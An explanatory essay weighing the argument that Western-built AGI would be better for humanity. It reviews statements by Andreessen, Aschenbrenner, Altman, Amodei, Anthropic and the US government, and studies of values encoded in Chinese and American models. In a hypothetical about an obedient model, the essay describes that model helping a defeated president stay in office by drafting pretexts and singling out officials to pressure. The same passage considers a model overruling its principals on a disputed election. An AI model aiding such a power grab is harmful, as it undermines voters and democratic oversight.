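# Would AGI Built in the West Be Better for Humanity? The "Western Values" Argument in US–China Competition

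## The argument, its premises and its terms

The "Western values" argument, in its everyday form, is that if artificial general intelligence is coming, it is better for America to build it than for China to. Politicians often put this in terms of power. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Supporters of the full argument think all of humanity would be better off, not only Americans, because they expect AI from a free country to carry liberal values, meaning individual rights, free expression, equality before the law, tolerance of different ways of life, and limits on those who rule.

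*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a June 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the preference for American AI "accepted wisdom in the West", though its writer admits to having seen no survey. In an earlier LessWrong post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is neither an American nor a Chinese citizen asked whether anybody had written down a justification. The writer also asked what it would even mean to align an AI with "Democracy" or "the American Constitution", and what life would be like for a non-citizen under either power.

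How much the answer matters depends on how powerful the AI is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* presents the reasoning that the more important you expect AI to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

### AGI, alignment and how developers train a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and stress that this is human-level AI, well short of the combined know-how of a whole economy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reserve the term for AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They note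 that others would call such a system a superintelligence, a word best kept for AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both kinds of definition, partly because it holds that human cognition is not general.

The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters to the argument. A country that can run millions of copies of an AI as capable as a well-educated adult has a huge economic advantage, but a country with sole use of a superintelligence might be able to overrule every other country. Claims about permanent dominance usually need something like superintelligence to be plausible, even when the people making them use the word AGI. These people fear, or hope for, lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. A lead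 is only the time by which one country's best systems are ahead of another's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make these systems. They first collect and filter vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples and acquires broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and they reward some outputs and penalise others, often according to what human raters prefer. Some developers also write a constitution or model specification, which states the values and rules they train the model to follow. Finally, developers build a product around the model, which may include a filter that blocks certain requests.

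Values can enter at any of these stages, through whoever picks the data, rates the answers, writes the specification or sets the filter. These people may live in different countries or work for different companies. The clearest example is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall it, and other people can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

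Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. An aligned AGI is not necessarily a good one, because it would pursue bad goals just as it would good ones if the people in charge of it wanted that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate the technical question of how to align an AI from the ethical question of which values to align it with.

### The argument in five premises

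With those terms in place, the argument goes like this:

1. The country that leads in AGI will have lasting influence on the world.
2. AI built in a country will serve the values that prevail there.
3. Liberal values lead to better outcomes than those of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China.
4. The better outcomes reach all of humanity.

So AGI built in the West would be better for humanity. Many people then add a further step:

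5. The difference outweighs the costs of racing, so the West should race.

Most of the chain appears in a few sentences of *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *2028* says that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape its rules and norms, and that these will help determine whether it is safe, whose security it protects and whose interests it serves. It adds that if repressive regimes lead AI development, the transition is less likely to go well for their own citizens "or anyone else", a phrase that introduces premise 4.

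The word "lasting" in Premise 1 obscures a disagreement. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarises the thinking behind Washington's strategy as a race with a finish line, where whoever crosses first wins a permanent advantage. Anthropic rejects that picture and expects an ongoing contest in which how widely each side's systems spread also matters. Arriving a month early could decide the outcome if there is a finish line, but otherwise the value of a lead depends entirely on what its holder does with it while it lasts.

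A related problem, raised in one reply to the LessWrong question *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, is that hardly anyone gets to make the usual choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. The more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6 months after. Premise 1 then has to be true of a few extra months of American lead, which is much harder to believe than the same claim about America alone having AGI.

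Even a large and durable lead would not make premise 2 true. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks American leaders tend to assume that if the United States wins the technical contest, its values will spread by themselves. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, offers the internet as a counterexample. American engineers built it on libertarian principles, but the CCP still turned it into an instrument of surveillance and censorship.

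Premise 3 is only a comparison, so someone can accept it and still think poorly of liberal societies, as long as they think the CCP's alternative is worse. Premise 4 has to be separate because a state can treat its own citizens well and care little about foreigners. It is the one that matters to the LessWrong writer who belongs to neither country.

Premise 5 does not follow from the other four, because America could finish ahead of China and still be worse off for having raced. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even if one gains power over the other. In an invented example, racing leaves America with 40 points and China with 10, while restraint would have left them with 70 and 60. America finishes far ahead of China but 30 points worse off than it would have been under restraint.

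Someone can believe something close to premises 1 to 4 and still want to slow down, as Amodei (2026) does in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. He still argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wants companies in democracies to coordinate on pacing, and democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes the United States can do this without giving up its lead.

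### Three readings of premise 2

Premises 1 and 5 are about countries, and premise 3 is about values. Only premise 2 connects them, and its phrase "serve the values that prevail there" can mean at least three things.

The argument can be a claim about the model itself. On this reading, training gives the system dispositions that show up whoever is using it, such as a readiness to criticise governments or a habit of avoiding the subject. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema meant something like this when she warned, in a remark that Drexel quotes, that China "will program the AI with Chinese values". Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Researchers can test this reading fairly directly by questioning models from different countries and comparing the answers.

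The argument can also be a claim about the people in control. On this reading, the model is a tool, perhaps a perfectly obedient one, and it matters that Americans build it because people with liberal values would then give the orders. Those people could be company executives or government officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei naming AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, since they control large data centres, train the models and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, one reader would rather risk control by the heads of the AI companies than by the CCP. The reply was that Washington would nationalise the companies before they gained that control. A chief executive and a president have different aims, and this version of the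 argument holds only if whichever of them ends up in charge has liberal values.

The institutional reading is that elections, courts, a free press and a legislature will hold the controllers to liberal values whether or not they personally share them. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* relies on this, arguing that American checks and balances might stop somebody who tried to concentrate power with an early AGI. Amodei seems to assume that the checks could fail. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his demand that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would not need to demand this if democratic governments were bound to behave well.

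Evidence for one reading of premise 2 gives little support to the others. A chatbot's fine defence of free speech is some evidence about the model, but almost none about what a president would do with it. Proponents who switch readings mid-argument can make premise 2 look much better supported than it is.

### Two test cases

The first case is a Chinese open-weight model that an American firm retrains and runs. For example, the American start-up Perplexity offered its users a version of DeepSeek-R1 with extra post-training to remove the censorship, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recalls in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI.

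On the controller reading, Perplexity's system served American values, because Perplexity's staff decided what it was for. It also served American values on the institutional reading, because American courts and laws bind the firm. On the model reading, the answer is unclear, because a second round of post-training might replace what the Chinese developer put in or might only cover part of it. If Perplexity had skipped the retraining, the system would still have had American controllers, but its dispositions would have come from the Chinese developer.

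On two of the three readings, then, premise 2 should be about who runs the AI and where they run it, not where it was built. Conversely, a Chinese ministry could download an American open-weight model, and it would first try to train away any liberal dispositions it found. Ding goes further and calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese set of AI technologies "fanciful at best".

The second case fits the argument less well. Suppose an American company builds a fully obedient model for the government, and a president who has just lost an election orders it to help him stay in office. The model drafts pretexts for throwing out the result and identifies the officials most likely to give in to pressure. By the narrow definition, the model is well aligned because it does what its user wants.

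The model reading fails here because a fully obedient system has no liberal values to act on. The controller reading also fails, because the controller is a man trying to overrule the voters. The outcome therefore depends on institutions, and whether judges, legislators, officials or the company itself can take the model away from him in time. AI may weaken those same people. Anthropic observes that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove this dependency. The paper is discussing the CCP, but the same reasoning applies to other governments. A president who once needed the cooperation of thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse, would need far fewer. One commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* calls it naive to think that "democracy" would control an American AGI, since the controller would be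 whoever held power at the time.

Developers could train the model to refuse such an order. That preserves the model reading, but the model is then no longer fully obedient, and everyone depends on the developers having chosen the right values and on the training having worked. Refusal looks clearly right when the president has plainly lost the election, but when the count is disputed and two courts disagree, a model that refuses the president is deciding a constitutional question on its own.

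### "Western", "American", "liberal" and "democratic"

People who make the argument often use these four words interchangeably, although their meanings differ. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, is Western but not American, and the same would be true of an AGI built by a Dutch company. The distinction matters little for now because, according to Anthropic, only the United States and China have well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. "The West" in premise 1 therefore means the United States, supported by its allies.

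A liberal democracy holds contested elections, and rights, courts and a free press limit whoever wins them. A society can be liberal or democratic without being both. Hong Kong in the 1980s had independent courts and a lively press, but London appointed its governor. Athenian citizens voted on nearly everything, and an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death for what he taught. A government is also not necessarily liberal because it is American. In 1850 the United States had a constitution, a free press and contested elections, but also more than three million slaves.

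Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are also liberal democracies, though they lie outside the usual West. Taiwan is the most telling case because it shows that premise 3 should not be put, as it often is, in terms of "Chinese values". *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* notes that Taiwan shares China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal than the mainland, so the problem is the CCP's system of government. Anthropic likewise says that its concern is with the CCP and not with the Chinese people. Premise 3 therefore compares liberal values with those of a ruling party, and a Taiwanese AGI would fall on the liberal side.

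## Who makes the argument, and what they say a lead would bring

Most of the well-known statements of the argument come from people who build AI or invest in it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published one of the bluntest in a June 2023 essay. It is nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*), and most of it tells people to stop worrying about AI. Near the end, however, Andreessen says he fears that China will win. He thinks the CCP wants AI purely to control its population, and that it will export this system wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money or offers popular apps. He takes his strategy from Ronald Reagan, "We win, they lose", and wants Western AI to dominate the world, "including ultimately inside China itself". Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated a copy of the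 essay, objects that the plan would also make Andreessen richer.

Andreessen asserts premises 1 to 3, then skips to premise 5. His passage about inequality does contain the beginnings of an argument for premise 4. He says that whoever owns a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible, so new technologies end up reaching everyone. That may well be true, but Chinese companies have the same incentive, so this argument gives people in Kenya or Brazil no reason to prefer American AI.

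Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put far more work into premise 1. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he expects AI to take over AI research and quickly improve itself into superintelligence. Its owner would then have the equivalent of billions of scientists and could make a century of military progress in under ten years, so a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons.

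To show how much a technological lead of decades matters in war, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself fast. He even expects that the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

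The Gulf War supports only the last step of this argument. It shows what an army can do with weapons it already has, and the coalition had spent decades building them and training people to use them. The dispute is over whether superintelligence could shrink the designing, testing and manufacturing to a year or two. The war is also an odd example of lasting influence, since the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power and he stayed for another 12 years.

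Once it was clear that America would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous technology in exchange for the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. People in China would share in the medicine and the wealth, but the CCP would still rule them. Andreessen wants American AI to dominate inside China. The two seem to be making the same argument, but they disagree about what premise 4 would mean for people in China, who are about a sixth of humanity.

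Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two possible futures in a Washington Post article that July. In one, America and its allies build a global AI that spreads the benefits, and in the other, authoritarian states use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote (reported in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). Altman asserts premises 1, 2 and 4 but barely argues for them. He comes closest when he remarks that America leads because its political system has empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics. That might explain how America got ahead, but it doesn't show what America would do with the lead.

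Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the fullest account from this period of how a lead would help other countries. He proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to it. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for support in promoting democracy. Eventually, in his account, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. He calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, had already argued that democracies could use a lead to advance global security and prosperity. Both writers refer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer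 to share civilian nuclear technology.

Amodei argues for premise 4, but his plan makes the benefit conditional on a country's government accepting the coalition's terms. A farmer whose ruler refuses them might wait years for the new medicines, though she had no say in the decision. Amodei also sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy by itself, because it is so useful for propaganda and surveillance. He says people who want AI to support democracy and individual rights will have to fight for it. In his version, premise 2 is a goal that democracies might fail to reach.

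### The American government's version

The Trump administration made a version of the argument official policy in July 2025. Its summary of *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the White House's *AI Action Plan* page states premise 1, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". Neither page gives a reason for this premise. Premise 4 hardly appears, since the promised golden age is "for the American people" and foreigners are mentioned mainly as allies and customers.

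The administration paid more attention to the models' output than Andreessen or Aschenbrenner had. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, says developers should build AI with free speech in mind from the start, and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". The Commerce Department is to test Chinese models for CCP talking points and censorship. American diplomats should press abroad for rules that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as the plan is quoted in a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

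It is less clear what American values are. The plan tells agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It also tells the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidelines on AI risk. Many Americans would call those removals ideological bias too. If "American values" means whatever the current administration prefers, the meaning of premise 2 could change after each election.

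### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* is the most detailed of these statements. It came out on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have the talent, energy and data to build frontier models but too few advanced chips, citing an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, by using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and by distillation, which means training their own models on answers harvested from American ones, often through fake accounts. The two scenarios differ in whether Washington stops this.

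In the first scenario it does, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to fix weaknesses in their software and set rules for AI. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies sell only to a few autocracies. More countries then want to join the American side, which enlarges the market for American AI and gives the coalition more say over global rules.

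In the second scenario, Washington does too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world, especially poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence there.

America still has the better models in the second scenario. Anthropic's introduction to the paper raises the possibility that China overtakes America, but the scenario describes a situation close to that of May 2026, when Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. This weakens premise 1, because a country could lead in AGI and still lose most of the influence to a rival with cheaper models.

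Anthropic's best concrete example of the value of a lead is in computer security. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. Ding, in ChinAI, replies that it is unclear whether Chinese law would have made the company share the model's discoveries with the government, and that much of Firefox turned out to be fairly well defended. A head start of a few months is still clearly useful when defenders can use it to fix vulnerabilities.

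Premise 2, that the political system where AI is built will shape its rules, has much less support. Anthropic describes in some detail how the CCP uses AI for censorship, for hacking, and for surveillance in Xinjiang, where it represses the Uyghurs. That is good evidence of what the CCP would do with better AI. In America's case, Anthropic mostly assumes the premise. The leading systems in its first scenario are "shaped by democratic values", but Anthropic says little about who would shape them or what would happen if an American government wanted something else.

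### Control of the AI, or values in the model

Most of these people worry about who will control AI, and they would worry just as much about a model with no political opinions. Altman warns that authoritarian governments could force companies to hand over users' data. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with robot police, who are frightening because they have no values of their own that might make them refuse an order. Andreessen scorns the idea of aligning AI with human values. "Whose human values?" he asks, and he expects the answer to be those of a small group of activists and officials who want to censor what AI may say, so his case can hardly depend on American companies training the right values into their models.

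A few people base the argument on the model itself. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, warns in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models contain "encoded values" that will affect how billions of devices interpret subjects like Tiananmen Square and free speech. The Action Plan's passage on open models makes a similar point, and Drexel thinks Washington should worry about encoded values much more than it does. On this version of the argument, a Chinese model could do harm just by answering people's questions, even in a country where the CCP has no power.

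The two versions also call for different remedies. Someone worried about the problem Horowitz describes could retrain the Chinese model or offer people a better one. Retraining would not stop the dictator Aschenbrenner fears, so he wants to keep the technology out of the CCP's hands.

### Would a lead last?

Ding's main objection to Anthropic concerns premise 1. He studies general-purpose technologies, which change many industries at once, and in more than ten cases he examined, they took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He expects AI to be slow too, because organisations have to change how they work before they get much out of it. His example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they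 spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. They also had to redefine their own jobs, and an army or a national economy has many more jobs to redefine.

If Ding is right, a 12-to-24-month lead would run out before most of the effects arrived, and the advantage would go to whichever country used AI best over decades. That could still be America, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate. The timescale also affects which policies are sensible. Export controls may push China into building its own advanced chips, which matters little if everything important happens by 2028 but a great deal if it takes until 2040.

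Chinese planners seem to see AI much as Ding does. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, and its top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Anthropic accepts that adoption matters but argues that new military abilities can reach the field "in weeks, not years". Ding traces that claim to a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

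The United States once had a lead in a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. Drexel writes that many of the scientists who built it expected it to give America a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years.

The obvious reply is that AI, unlike electricity, is already helping to build better versions of itself. A reader commenting on Ding's article makes this point and complains that he dismisses the possibility in one sentence. Anthropic expects the process to favour whoever has the most chips, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better models that can run the next experiments themselves. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. Faster progress could greatly widen the gap between a leading country and its rival. A one-year lead would make a country's AI twice as good as its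 rival's if AI doubled in ability every year, but about 4,000 times as good if it doubled every month.

Unlike electricity, AGI could also do nearly all the thinking needed to put it to use. A factory owner in 1900 who bought an electric motor still needed people to work out how to rearrange the factory around it. With AGI, the slow reorganization Ding describes might go much faster. The OpenAI engineers in his example had to spend their Fridays cleaning up because their AI could not yet do that part of the job.

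But in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei himself expected AI to help create more powerful AI and still thought this would matter less than people imagine, because things other than intelligence would limit progress. Someone still has to build the factories and run the physical tests. Fast progress also doesn't make a lead permanent. A country that is a year behind gets everything a year later, unless the leader uses that year to stop it. Aschenbrenner describes a leader that could do this by force, and Anthropic describes one that could do it by withholding chips.

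Premise 1 is therefore easiest to believe about things a small group can do as soon as it has the model, such as breaking into computer networks. It is much harder to believe about how people in other countries will be governed 50 years later, unless the leader is willing and able to impose its will on them.

Ding also objects that there are far more than two possible futures. China could keep pace in AI without repression spreading around the world, and a country could easily end up running a Chinese model on American chips under its own privacy laws. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that since the internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran, there is no better reason to expect Chinese internet technology to make free countries repressive. Ding thinks the same about AI.

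One weakness of the comparison is that governments choose much of the technology they use. A dictator will block a tool that helps dissidents and pay for one that helps the police, so surveillance technology may spread more easily than the free internet did. Yoo and Mueller discuss only governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. People under authoritarian governments could still be much worse off if their rulers could buy better Chinese AI.

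### The China argument as a lobbying tool

Ding accuses Anthropic of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes, and AI companies have long brought up China when they want something from Washington. Transformer has collected many examples. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

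In 2024, California considered a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. In another policy paper, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of America's total capacity.

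The argument seems to persuade policymakers. Andreessen said that his conversations about AI policy in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023). The Action Plan advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they hand out federal money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this is close to what several major companies had recommended. It is also close to a proposal that had already failed in Congress, so the companies may not be solely responsible for it.

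None of this makes the argument false. A company can profit from a claim that is true, so the argument has to be judged on the evidence. Companies also disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company recommends a policy that suits it. At least one of them must be wrong about what would help America, but no one can tell which from their motives.

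Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essays that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essays to make money, or he may have invested because he believed what he had written. Critics also have financial backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded research groups that helped shape the American policy of containing China's AI.

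A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. AI companies hold much of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and outsiders have to take some of it on trust. It is reasonable to trust a company a little less when the policies it wants depend on what that evidence shows. The best defence of premise 1 against Ding's argument depends on the same evidence.

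## Whether a model takes on the values of the country that built it

Researchers have tested many times whether a model takes on the values of the country that built it, and their results seem to conflict. In one large study, Chinese models answered moral questions the way Americans do. In another, models described politicians in ways that reflected their makers' region. Both results can be right, because values get into a model in several ways that affect different subjects.

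### How values get into a model

A model first picks up values from its training text. If most of that text about divorce was written by people who accept it, the model will probably write about divorce as they do. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments can influence this text without dealing with an AI company. They searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state, and found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. These made up 1.64% of the total, but the share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Because 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, blocking official websites would not remove most of them.

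To test the effect of such text, the team gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, additional pre-training on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while the retrained one answered that it is not and cited China's "people's democracy".

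Influence of this kind depends more on language than on who builds the model. Commercial American models also give more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, and newer models show the same pattern. Across 37 countries, the models' answers in a country's language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that American developers have been unintentionally importing other governments' propaganda.

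Post-training has more to do with who built the model. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training. They made up incidents between pairs of countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it strayed into its airspace, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1.

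Qwen even did this with eight invented countries, favouring "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. The French model Mistral put Bretherland first.

These are small models, though, and a split of six to one could easily be luck. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly on China's side, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly the other way. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether anyone at Alibaba intended this result or whether it was a side effect of training for something else.

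The most deliberate way to give a model values is to write them into its constitution or specification. If Anthropic or OpenAI wanted its model to refuse to help a president stay in office after losing an election, it would put that rule there. But each company writes its own document, and another American company could leave the rule out or write the opposite. Whether the model would follow the document under pressure is a separate question.

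Finally, governments can legally require developers to build in particular values. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires adherence to "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Article 17 requires a security assessment before the launch of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

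The regulator also checks on companies afterwards. During a 2025 campaign, the developer Baichuan stopped using data sources that officials called questionable, and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

The nearest American equivalent is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It puts into effect the Action Plan's rule that agencies should buy only unbiased models, which it defines as truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order covers only what the government buys, so an American company that dislikes it can give up federal contracts and keep selling the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment can't launch its service.

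Both rules have the problem that an official has to decide what is acceptable. Tijl De Bie, a professor at Ghent University who studies ideology in language models, says in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". If he is right, an order to be neutral is in practice an order to match some official's idea of neutrality. The American government is a big customer, so companies may well adjust the model they sell to everybody. Still, the American order doesn't ban criticism of the president, while the Chinese rules leave very little room for criticism of the CCP.

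### Twenty models take two moral surveys

The best evidence that Chinese models don't have especially Chinese values comes from Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. Thousands of people in both countries had already answered the same questions, so the team could compare each model's answers with those from each country.

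In one survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well 36 statements on care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The team had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. They also used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people, about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified. Each model took both surveys 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. The team then repeated the process after telling each model that it was Chinese or American.

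Someone who rates everything a 4 or a 5 may have the same priorities as someone whose ratings stay near 2, so Haslett and colleagues rescaled each respondent's ratings to make zero that respondent's average. They then compared respondents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of ratings have the same pattern and −1 when the patterns are opposite.

Suppose a model's rescaled ratings for care, equality, loyalty and purity are (1, 1, −1, −1), so it puts care and equality above loyalty and purity. One person's ratings are (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). Multiplying the two ratings for each value and adding the results gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3. The cosine similarity is this sum divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 2 for the model and about 1.58 for the person, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 3.16, or about 0.95.

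A second person's ratings are (0, −1, 1, 0), with loyalty well above equality. The products add up to −2 and the lengths are 2 and about 1.41, so the similarity is −0.71. The model's priorities are close to the first person's and nearly the reverse of the second's.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents. This skew was roughly 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference. The skew appeared even though the team compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, and telling a model that it was Chinese reduced the skew only slightly.

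A few topics explain most of the result. Americans and models gave care their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave it average ones. Americans and models were also more willing than Chinese respondents to justify homosexuality and casual sex, and less willing to justify corporal punishment or claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. If anything, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

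Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because developers keep their training data secret. One possible cause is that about half the text on the internet is in English. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and a model trained on another model's answers might pick up its values. Developers also commonly train their assistants to be harmless, which is close to the questionnaire's definition of care.

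The result has some weak points. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, which makes them a poor baseline for testing whether a model resembles Chinese people. However, every model leaned towards the Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey didn't have this problem, but five of the 20 models refused to answer some of its questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the 0.30 and the 0.03 come from the other 15.

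A bigger problem for premise 2 is that the study's 19 questions cover tolerance of different ways of life fairly well but include almost nothing about free expression or limits on rulers, the liberal values that people worried about a Chinese AGI care about most. The study had to exclude the World Values Survey's questions about political regimes because they lacked Chinese answers.

### Do newer models show the same thing?

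Haslett's team tested models from 2025 and earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. Farid, Lin and colleagues ran the closest later test, in a revised version of their 2025 paper *One Model, Many Morals*. They gave 13 open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, moral dilemmas in six languages and asked them to reason step by step.

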